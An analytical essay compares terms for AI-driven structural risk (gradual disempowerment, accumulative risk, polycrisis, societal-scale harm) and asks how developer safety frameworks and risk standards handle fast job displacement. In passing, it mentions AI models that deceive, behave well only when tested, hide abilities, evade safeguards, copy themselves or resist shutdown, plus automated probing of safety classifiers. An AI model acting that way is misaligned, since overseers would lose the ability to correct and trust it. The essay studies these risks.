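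Such a decade would bring what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "grand challenges", developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might matter morally. The challenges also include opportunities, such as much better ways of making collective decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems, and that aligning AI would not be enough to prepare for them.

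The scarce resource here is the capacity to decide. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. If technology had moved ten times faster while diplomacy kept its actual pace, diplomats would have faced 230 years' worth of new technology before signing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technologies spread slowly is a partial answer. Many of the inventions from such a decade would have to wait for factories, regulators and customers. But a new weapon can change world politics as soon as one government has it, so slow diffusion protects us less from the most dangerous inventions than from the loss of clerical jobs.

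The name "grand challenges" covers too many kinds of harm. The list includes AI takeover and highly destructive technologies, which a malicious person could misuse. The challenges have in common that they might all arrive within a few years. Research funders also use "grand challenge" for an inspiring goal, such as eliminating a disease, so a listener might not recognise it as a warning.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, describe artificial general intelligence as an "endogenous" shock, one that comes from inside human society, because it amplifies the intelligence, power and contradictions that people already have. They argue that it removes what slows people and institutions down, which shortens timescales and takes away a margin of error that has let inconsistent values and systems of government survive. The tribunal had such a margin while appealing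 was tiresome. The word "shock" is less apt because it suggests a single blow, while the flood of appeals continues year after year.

### What happens to the five cases

In the table, "transition risk" has its climate-finance meaning, extended from investors to everyone who bears a loss. "Outpaced adaptation" covers only harm that the same change would not have caused at a slower pace.

| Case | Transformative, by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels | Transition risk | Outpaced adaptation, from Maham and Küspert |
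|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack | No | No | No, for a single attack |
| B: disobedient model | No, unless people permanently lose control | No | No |
| C: flooded tribunal | No: more judges could repair it | Yes | Yes |
| D: ten million jobs in four years | Narrowly, if the jobs never return | Yes, high | Yes |
| D: ten million jobs in twenty years | Narrowly, if the jobs never return | Yes, but low | No |
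| E: decisions handed to AI over thirty years | Yes, perhaps radically | No: the harm is in the destination | Probably not |

"Transformative" best fits case E, the slowest of the five. Case D doesn't meet Karnofsky's standard in either version, because ten million jobs are far fewer than most of the world's jobs. So a change can be much too fast for the people it affects without being transformative in his sense.

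Case E is less certain under outpaced adaptation than it looks in the table. Thirty years is long enough to react to a problem that people recognise, but institutions might hand over decisions so gradually that nobody recognises one. Slowing down would then help very little, so the strict reading probably excludes Case E.

### Do these names describe only how change feels?

One could object that all these words describe what a change is like to live through, but not how it does harm. A minister who hears that AI will be disruptive learns that the next few years may be hard, but not whether to hire judges, pay for retraining or regulate a developer. She would at least learn from "structural" that punishing one person won't solve the problem.

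This seems right about "transformative", "disruption" and "shock" when they stand alone. The best defence of these words is that a term for general conditions can be useful even if it doesn't identify a cause. A fire service needs a word for drought, for example, even though droughts don't start fires. 80,000 Hours treats rapid transformation as a condition that makes other dangers more likely and harder to handle. A misaligned AI system could more easily gather the resources to disempower people if businesses and governments had already given it important work. Automated research might produce new weapons faster than anyone could build defences against them. Maham and Küspert similarly think that rapid progress heightens the other risks on their list.

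The defence justifies paying attention to speed, but mainly because fast change affects misuse and misalignment. The tribunal and the clerks would be harmed even if both of those problems were solved. 80,000 Hours also says that malicious use and deceptive AI could be catastrophic without any broad transformation, so those risks don't depend on the backdrop either.

"Outpaced adaptation" is easier to justify because it describes how the harm comes about. "Transition risk" describes this almost as well when people use it with a timetable. Anyone who uses "outpaced adaptation" still has to specify which change, whose adaptation and over what period. For the tribunal, that means comparing the number of appeals that arrive each year with the number its judges can decide.

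## Are "gradual disempowerment" and "accumulative risk" names for the same thing?

"Gradual disempowerment" and "accumulative risk" name two different ways AI might do its worst damage in small steps. In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over a society that may keep running smoothly. Accumulative risk is the danger that one harm after another weakens a society until a shock brings it down. Researchers usually present both as existential risks, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose its chance of a good future.

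### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people openly steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people, and the paper suggests this may matter more. A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers educated. A dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could do without its people.

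AI could remove the need for human participation in the economy, government and culture. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might come to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Ideas that ruin the people who believe them have tended to die out with those people, but AI systems could keep spreading them.

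None of this requires a plot or a malfunction. A company that insists on human approval for every decision would be slower than its rivals and might go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues call an institution "misaligned" when it stops giving people what they want. This differs from misalignment in an AI system, because each system might be following its instructions faithfully.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that if people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, they will lose influence over the other two as well. Suppose wages disappear and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Households can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that have grown rich on AI can use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and so remove limits on AI that would have protected people's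 jobs.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose people's combined income doubles from 90 to 180 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 1,800 (the numbers are invented). Their share of the economy falls from 90% to 10%, and most production serves some other purpose. This is relative disempowerment, and living standards alone wouldn't reveal it. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

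### Would people let this happen?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that people would stop earning wages but finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated, because people could own capital and have capable AI systems invest it for them. He takes more seriously a version of the theory in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, but he thinks it is less plausible than a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI.

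Capital is less secure than this suggests. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but in an economy without wages they would have nothing to fall back on. Ownership also lasts only as long as a state enforces it, and the state would need its citizens less than it does now. Davidson's objection works best for people who already own a lot and live under a government that keeps its promises.

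A commenter on the forum version of *Gradual disempowerment* expects the same pressures to leave a few people, or plainly misaligned AI systems, in charge. There would then be a culprit, and "disempowerment of humanity" would be a misleading description of some humans overpowering the rest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks people will keep handing over power voluntarily, so disempowerment will happen by default if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if every AI system is aligned with its user and developer.

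*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the theory's assumption that institutions now serve people well enough to notice and correct their mistakes. If they don't, AI has less good behaviour to erode. But a society that already struggles to agree on facts would be worse at recognising the problem, so if anything this objection makes the danger look more urgent.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most thorough criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He objects that theories of gradual catastrophe depict societies sliding towards disaster without resisting, and include only the feedback that makes things worse. People interpret new technology, form movements against it and sometimes change how it develops. They also react to what they expect. For example, a solvent bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw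 their money. Jedlička proposes the name "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting extremely advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived.

Jedlička overstates how passive these imagined societies are. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that AI surveillance might let a state predict and prevent protests. But they say little about when resistance would succeed, so Jedlička is right that more outcomes are possible than they describe. Some of those outcomes are no better, since a mass movement against AI might stop gradual disempowerment but might also start a conflict that brings down a weakened society.

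People can't resist a change they don't notice, and *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture. Someone whose tastes have shifted under AI's influence won't feel that they have lost anything. This is plausible, but it goes too far if it means that people's contentment is never evidence against disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Showing that AI has taken influence away from people therefore requires evidence other than the change in taste.

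*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies "situational disempowerment" in individuals' real use of language models, and distinguishes it from the more permanent and widespread kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. For situational disempowerment to lead to the wider kind, teams of people and AI systems would have to produce work that reflects human values less well than the work of people alone. They would also have to win business anyway because they were more efficient. Competition could then spread work that nobody would have chosen for its values. Evidence of situational disempowerment supports only the first of these steps.

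### Damage that accumulates until a shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. The "decisive" route is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The same event might have done little harm to a healthier society.

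Her main illustration is set in 2040. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, too quickly for workers to move into new ones. Surveillance and fake media have destroyed trust, and criminals can get into important networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, riots follow, and distrust makes it impossible to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

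The idea of resilience can be made more exact with a simple model. Let $R$ be the largest shock a society could survive, $d$ the resilience it loses to disruptions each year, and $r$ the resilience it restores through repairs. As long as damage exceeds repair,

$$R_{\text{next year}} = R - d + r.$$

Suppose $R$ starts at 100, and each year disruptions lower it by 8 and repairs raise it by 5. After 17 years, $R$ is 49, and a shock of 50 would destroy the society, though it would have survived the same shock at the start. If disruptions lower $R$ by 16 a year, it falls below 50 after five years. If repairs keep up with the damage, $R$ never falls that low. The accumulative route therefore has a speed threshold much like the one in the backlog model, although Kasirzadeh doesn't put it this way.

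One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered. A second objection is that nobody could track so many small harms. She answers that this complexity is realistic, and that governments should develop ways to detect when harms are approaching a critical point. Her answer is a good reason to study the problem, but such a warning system doesn't exist yet.

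The collapse Kasirzadeh imagines would be obvious to everyone living through it. Relative disempowerment might be almost invisible, because shops would still be stocked and elections would still happen on time. Either could happen without the other. A society could hand its decisions to AI and become very good at surviving blackouts, or it could collapse while people still made all the important decisions.

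### Polycrisis and the "hot mess"

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) proposes that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe. He defends these claims only as plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately focuses on how things might go wrong.

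The second claim does most of the work. Bales argues that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Responding to frequent cyberattacks or other emergencies uses up money and staff, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
- Rich people who can buy private healthcare and security have less reason to fix public problems.
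- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

In the terms of the backlog model, these harms reduce adaptation capacity just when people need more of it.

Bales is unusually clear about speed. He assumes that AI makes society change faster and that some harm will come from failure to adapt. But he also assumes that people can still follow events with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions, which rules out upheavals that take only days or hours. Cases C and D both fall within that range of speeds. However, the word "polycrisis" doesn't refer to pace, and his list of harms includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are misuse.

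He thinks a polycrisis could end in extreme concentration of power, a takeover by AI, or a world in which AI systems make most of the decisions that shape society. He cites both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for the last outcome. Accumulated damage could lead to disempowerment, because a government that can't cope might hand over more decisions to AI than it otherwise would.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, calls a similar idea a "hot mess". In a July 2026 essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he uses the term as a catch-all for disasters with no single cause. He lists it alongside misuse, misalignment, concentration of power, and a global shift towards authoritarian countries. He guesses that if artificial general intelligence turns out badly, the result will be a hot mess.

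Barak's reason is that AI will probably bring radical economic, social and political changes quickly. Each of the other dangers could then occur in a form too mild to be a catastrophe but bad enough to make the world less stable. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he draws a comparison with the First World War.

In one scenario, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest clients. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government panics and stops the general release of new models. American development continues in secret, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

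Barak may well be right, but partly because of how he draws the category. A catch-all that includes every mixture of the other dangers is bound to look likely. His guess also gives a planner little to work with, since it doesn't identify which mixture to prepare for. It is a better argument for taking moderate harms seriously than for using "hot mess" as the name of a risk. (Barak himself expects that things will more likely than not go well.)

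### Societal-scale harm and a tree of culprits

"Societal-scale" describes the size of a harm. *TASRA* (Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, 2023) uses the term for harm to a whole society, including harm to individuals or groups if it is widespread enough. It then sorts these harms by who is accountable, using a decision tree based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they intended it.

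1. Diffusion of responsibility: no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm.
2. Bigger than expected: one team is responsible, but its system affects far more of society than it foresaw.
3. Worse than expected: the developers wanted a large effect and thought it would be good.
4. Wilful indifference: the developers don't care enough about the harm to prevent it.
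5. Criminal weaponisation: criminals use the technology to do harm.
6. State weaponisation: a state does so.

The first branch includes both their fastest example and one of their slowest. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes, but people were able to reverse the damage. The slow example is a fictional "production web", in which companies automate their management to keep up with rivals and increasingly trade with other automated companies. Life improves for most people at first. But the companies come to need nothing from humans, and by the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, people depend on them too much to shut them down. We therefore can't infer how quickly a harm develops, or whether people can undo it, from the fact that nobody in particular was responsible.

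The tribunal in case C could belong on several branches. If many companies sell agents that write appeals, responsibility is diffuse. If one company's free agent becomes unexpectedly popular, the impact is bigger than expected, and if the company sees the damage and carries on, it is wilfully indifferent. Critch and Russell suggest that AI systems should take account of how many copies are running. One copy can safely recommend a walk in Central Park, but if a million copies do so, the park becomes too crowded to move in. This advice is harder to apply to appeals than to parks, because a claimant has the same right to appeal however many others do.

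### Speed, reversibility and culprits compared

The names differ most in whether people could undo the harm.

| Name | How fast? | Can people undo it? | Is there a culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Many small steps, over an unspecified time | Not once it is complete | None needed |
| Accumulative risk | A slow build-up, then a sudden collapse | Often during the build-up, but not after the collapse | Perhaps for the trigger, but not for the whole |
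| Societal-scale harm | Anything from minutes to decades | Sometimes | Depends on the branch of the tree |
| Polycrisis | Fast, but slow enough to follow | Less and less, as capacity falls | Several, for different harms |
| "Hot mess" | Radical changes in a short time | Not specified | No single one |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for the first row. People must have lost meaningful influence and also permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. A society with very little influence today hasn't necessarily met the second condition. Laws and officials might also stay in place long after people have lost real influence, so a formal right to switch off an AI system doesn't prove that anyone still can.

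The next table sorts the five cases. "Hot mess" is missing because almost anything could be one of its ingredients.

| Case | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk | Branch of the accountability tree | Polycrisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyberattack | No | Possibly the trigger | Criminal or state weaponisation, if the harm is widespread | One ingredient |
| B: disobedient model | No: this is the more familiar danger | One disruption, unless it is decisive by itself | Worse than expected, if the harm is widespread | One ingredient |
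| C: flooded tribunal | No: more judges could repair it | One disruption | Usually diffusion of responsibility | One ingredient |
| D: ten million jobs in four years | No, while the economy still needs people elsewhere | A large disruption | Diffusion of responsibility | A large ingredient |
| D: ten million jobs in twenty years | No, for the same reason | Barely: people adapt as jobs go | Diffusion of responsibility, for any lasting harm | A small ingredient |
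| E: decisions handed to AI over thirty years | Yes | Only if it also weakens society against shocks | Diffusion of responsibility | One possible ending |

Gradual disempowerment fits only case E. Accumulative risk and polycrisis distinguish the two versions of case D, since damage from the slower one is easier to repair. But both terms also cover many other contributing harms, including an ordinary cyberattack, so neither is a precise name for fast, society-wide change.

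### A gradual change can still be too fast

"Gradual" in *Gradual Disempowerment* means that AI need not make a sudden leap or seize power, but people may still have little time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may spread faster than regulators can adapt, and that new forms of manipulation may appear faster than people learn to resist them. Change that comes in small steps can also delay the response. Barak observes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, which is diffuse and politically contested.

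Suppose a tax office hands another thirtieth of its decisions to AI every year. It can take those decisions back as long as its staff still make at least half of all decisions, because enough of them know the work to train others. That stops being possible after year 15. If the harm becomes noticeable in year 12, when AI makes 40% of the decisions, the office has three years to respond. If retraining takes five years, it is already too late, even though the whole change takes thirty.

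At half the pace, the office would have six years, which is enough. But if the harm becomes noticeable only when AI makes 60% of the decisions, the office will find out too late however slow the change is. The office would then need a warning that doesn't depend on anyone noticing harm.

In case D, rising unemployment would reveal the backlog within a year or two. Case E has no backlog, so unemployment would give no warning. Officials would have to check whether people could still take decision-making back from AI, perhaps by making staff work without it for a week. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Both measures could look healthy in case D while 6.8 million clerks waited for work.

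## How does managing this risk differ from managing misuse and misalignment?

A company that fears its model could help hackers or disobey its developers can test the model and hold it back if the results are bad. No company can prevent the loss of ten million clerical jobs this way, because the losses would come from thousands of employers using several companies' models. This difference affects every step of risk management.

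Risk managers usually work in a cycle. They identify what could go wrong, analyse how likely and how severe it is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards, and then they monitor what happens. The Code of Practice published by the European Commission sets out such a cycle for developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign it must complete the cycle before they release a model, and repeat it if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. Each risk also needs a risk owner, the person or body responsible for assessing and reducing it.

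The table compares a cyberattack (case A), a disobedient model (case B) and the four-year version of case D. The last column is a sketch, because neither the code nor the company frameworks below set out these steps for job losses.

| | A: cyberattack | B: disobedient model | D: ten million jobs in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed? | One model's hacking ability | One model's behaviour, and its ability to escape control | All the AI systems that do clerical work, and the economy's capacity to re-employ clerks |
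| Who is the risk owner? | An executive at the developer | An executive at the developer | Nobody for the whole; a labour ministry comes closest |
| What counts as evidence? | Hacking tests, and attempts to get past the safeguards | Tests for deception, and records of what the model did | Jobs lost and clerks re-employed each year, by place and occupation |
| What triggers action? | The model reaches a capability threshold | The model deceives people, or could do serious damage if it did | More clerks lose jobs than find them |
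| What is a safeguard? | Refusals, vetted users, protection against theft | Better training, limited access, monitoring | Retraining, income support, slower replacement |
| What needs monitoring? | Attempted attacks | Unauthorised actions | The size of the backlog |

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards.

### Five developers, each below the limit

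Cases A and B enter the code's cycle automatically, because large cyberattacks and loss of control are on its compulsory list. Case D enters only if a company considers risks to economic security and concludes that its own model creates one.

To analyse the risk of misuse, engineers give the model hacking tasks. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a model is safe from misuse. The developer can show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the developer can't show this, specialists try to defeat the safeguards, with extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. Misalignment is harder to test for, since a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Shah and colleagues therefore don't rely on training alone. They would also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

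A test can show that a model can process invoices, but not how many invoice clerks will lose their jobs. The code lets companies use evidence from outside the model, including market analyses, forecasts and interviews. But each company assesses only the risks from its own model, and this approach can fail badly even if every assessment is honest.

Suppose five developers each supply employers with AI systems that replace 500,000 clerks a year, and the economy can re-employ 800,000 clerks a year in total. Each developer could correctly report that its systems alone would create no backlog of unemployed clerks. Together, the five developers' systems replace 2.5 million a year, so the backlog grows by 1.7 million a year. If one developer withdrew its model, the other four developers' systems would still replace two million clerks a year, and probably more once its customers had switched.

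Companies that sign the code must next decide what risk is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the current model hasn't reached, and allow a safety margin in case their tests missed something. For risks outside the compulsory list, they may choose other criteria if capability tiers don't fit, so a developer could in principle adopt a limit on job losses.

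An AI developer doesn't need much political authority to prevent misuse such as attacks on hospitals, because almost nobody benefits from them. To manage the risk of fast, society-wide change, it would have to decide how much unemployment is worth accepting in return for cheaper services. Replacing clerks with AI benefits customers and shareholders while the clerks suffer most of the harm, and an AI company has no obvious right to settle that conflict for a whole country.

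Safeguards against misuse are easier to test than measures to help people adjust to fast social change. In 2026 Anthropic built an automated system to find ways round the classifiers (filters) that stop its models helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how the company compared the results with what outside experts had found in its bug bounties, which pay people for discovering weaknesses. A government can run trials of a retraining course too, but it has to wait years to learn whether the trainees kept their new jobs. Even then, a course that works for 2,000 people may fail for two million who all want the same vacancies.

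Monitoring under the code includes reporting serious incidents. A developer has five days to report that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties only work for events that happen on a particular day. Case D would consist of millions of lawful redundancies, none of which would count as an incident under the code.

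Developers must also monitor their models' wider effects and, with some exceptions, update the reports on their best models at least every six months. That might be often enough to notice case D, although the backlog would grow by 850,000 people between reports. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, which doesn't run employment services.

The code has strict rules about who is responsible for a risk within a company. An executive such as the head of research manages the risk, and another executive, who must not be responsible for developing the product, monitors how well they do it. A board committee oversees both. This deals sensibly with conflicts of interest, but it assumes that the company controls the source of the risk. In case D, each employer is responsible for its own redundancies and a labour minister answers for unemployment, but neither controls how many employers replace their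 clerks at once.

### What company frameworks track and leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had frameworks for severe risks before the EU published its code. Their published frameworks discuss misuse and misalignment at length but set no threshold for fast, society-wide change driven by AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created "research" categories for less well-understood dangers, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). These dangers include a model hiding its abilities, evading safeguards, copying itself or preventing a shutdown, which are forms of case B.

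OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives five criteria for choosing which risks to track: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A capability has to meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Case D is severe and measurable, but it builds up over four years and every clerk eventually finds work. It therefore fails the last criterion unless lost years of a career count as irremediable, and by that standard almost any serious harm would count.

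The last criterion is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, because people can wait to act on a harm until they see it if it develops slowly and they can repair it. However, it misses harms, such as the flooded tribunal, that develop over years but still faster than the people responsible can respond.

Reaching a threshold can change what a company does. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" rating in biology or cybersecurity triggers security controls and safeguards against misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified its response to the higher rating, "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this possibility and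 the attack on Hugging Face had made stronger monitoring and containment during training more urgent. OpenAI confirmed the rating in September. Job losses among clerks, however large, would not have triggered a similar response.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access to sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. The policy gives "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as an example of a catastrophe, which might describe a very large version of case D. But none of the thresholds measures job losses, and Anthropic leaves less extreme harms to its usage rules and its research on social effects. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

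Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on capability thresholds. Shah and colleagues describe the framework as how the company carries out its strategy against misuse. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded the framework's treatment of misalignment.

Omissions from these frameworks also affect the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that 11 companies followed Anthropic in adopting similar frameworks, and that legislators in California, New York and the EU built on them.

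### Google DeepMind's reasons for leaving structural risk out

Shah and colleagues give two reasons for excluding structural risk from their plan. They consider it a much bigger category than the other types of risk, and each structural risk often needs its own approach. They also think structural risks would be much harder for developers to address, because reducing them often requires new norms or institutions.

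The second reason is convincing when it comes to treating the risk, because Google DeepMind can't hire judges for a tribunal or decide how long unemployed clerks receive benefits. It is a weaker reason not to identify or monitor the risk, because a developer may know before any ministry does that customers have started using its models to write appeals or process invoices.

The first reason is partly right. The same restrictions on users can help against both hackers and makers of biological weapons, but no similar measure addresses both a loss of trust in elections and a shortage of judges. Still, the backlog model can be used to assess both the tribunal and the clerks, even though they need different remedies.

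The plan from Shah and colleagues also includes one measure that looks a lot like help with adaptation. Against misuse, they suggest "societal readiness mitigations", such as using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers find them. The developer doesn't own the infrastructure, but it can still help those who do. By the same logic, the developer could give the tribunal a tool that sorts appeals. This would help the clerks less, because their main problem is a lack of jobs.

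The paper is a plan for technical research, so the exclusion should not be read as indifference. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture", with governance as the other half. They add that better alignment techniques would let governments regulate models using rules that are hard to state precisely. For example, a government might require an appeals agent to warn claimants when a case is hopeless. That could reduce the flood of appeals, though not by much if most are sound. No comparable rule about model behavior would give clerks more time to find work.

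### A threshold for the speed of AI research

Anthropic comes closest to setting a threshold on speed. Its fourth threshold covers AI systems that greatly accelerate research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

A model could meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold could also be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress as a whole to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, rather than, say, more staff or computing power.

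"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold improvement. Two normal years would bring a $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold improvement, so progress at twice the rate means improving 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

An earlier wording of the threshold could be read as meaning a doubling of researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) later ruled out that reading. The distinction matters because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

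Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from almost none in February, and contributing to about 90%. "Leading" meant that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). These figures measure Claude's share of the work, not the rate of progress. If the tasks it led were the easy ones, Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling that rate.

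In early November, Anthropic was still telling investors that it might soon reach the threshold and that it hadn't always noticed accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it announced a formal finding that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this finding on its overall pace and on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

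Anthropic had agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

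However, this threshold measures the pace of AI development, not social change. If AI progress doubled but contracts, old software and cautious managers kept employers from replacing their clerks for twenty years, Anthropic would have met its threshold even though no clerk would have to wait for work. If AI progress stopped completely but employers spent four years installing the models they already have, and those models were good enough, 6.8 million clerks would end up waiting for work even though nobody would be near the threshold.

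Anthropic's planned response is also aimed at other dangers. The company promises ambitious security research, records of all important AI development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. These measures would help against thieves, disloyal employees and misaligned models. Anthropic says it is concerned that weapons, sabotage and other threats could develop very quickly once AI speeds up AI research, which is a good reason to have the threshold. For a labour ministry, the threshold is at best an early warning that more capable models might let employers replace more clerks sooner.

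### Can standard methods manage a risk without an owner?

Risk managers had general methods long before AI companies wrote their frameworks. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that ISO 31000, an international standard for managing any kind of risk, defines risk management as coordinated activities "to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". The cycle of identifying, analysing, deciding, treating and monitoring fits this definition well when one organisation is in charge.

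A labour ministry is also an organisation, so it could use ISO 31000, the risk management standard, to manage a backlog of displaced clerks. But everyone involved could follow the standard perfectly and still leave the backlog unmanaged, because ISO defines risk in relation to an organisation's objectives. An employer that replaces 200 clerks may be meeting its objectives, and the developer has sold a reliable product. Unless the ministry has made it an objective to keep job losses within what the economy can absorb, no organisation will list their combined effect in its risk register.

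The American standards agency NIST has a voluntary framework that asks organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their AI risks. It explicitly includes harm to interconnected systems such as global finance or supply chains, so it is broad enough to cover fast, society-wide change. But it is mainly for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, so it helps each of them think about this risk without making any of them responsible for managing it across society.

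Pathway modelling, another method, traces how a hazard leads to an event and then to a harm. Chin (2025) applies it to six risks in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, and avoids the more common name "threat modelling" because it suggests that somebody is making a threat. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, and a developer can reduce it at the source. For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing workers, and the harm is people losing their autonomy.

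Chin observes that the hazard in the second chain is mostly something people want. A developer can't remove it without removing the benefits, so most of the work has to happen later in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. He concludes that many of the risks he studied lie outside developers' control.

This helps identify who could intervene and where. But each of Chin's diagrams shows only one scenario, and he assigns no probabilities or severities. The diagrams also leave out rates of change, so they can't distinguish the two versions of case D, and neither can the single-change definition of structural risk.

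Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for risks that arise from complicated interactions. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it from a theory that treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. They look for ways control could fail even if every part works as designed. A controller might not take a necessary action, or it might take a harmful one, act too early or too late, or stop too soon.

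STPA is promising for fast change because it considers whether an action comes too late. Suppose a labour ministry learns about clerical job losses from statistics that take six months to appear. Parliament needs another year to approve money for retraining, and colleges need two more years to recruit teachers and train the first group of clerks. Help would arrive three and a half years after the losses began, and in case D almost six million clerks would already be waiting for it. The analysis would show this before anyone lost a job, and which delay was worth shortening.

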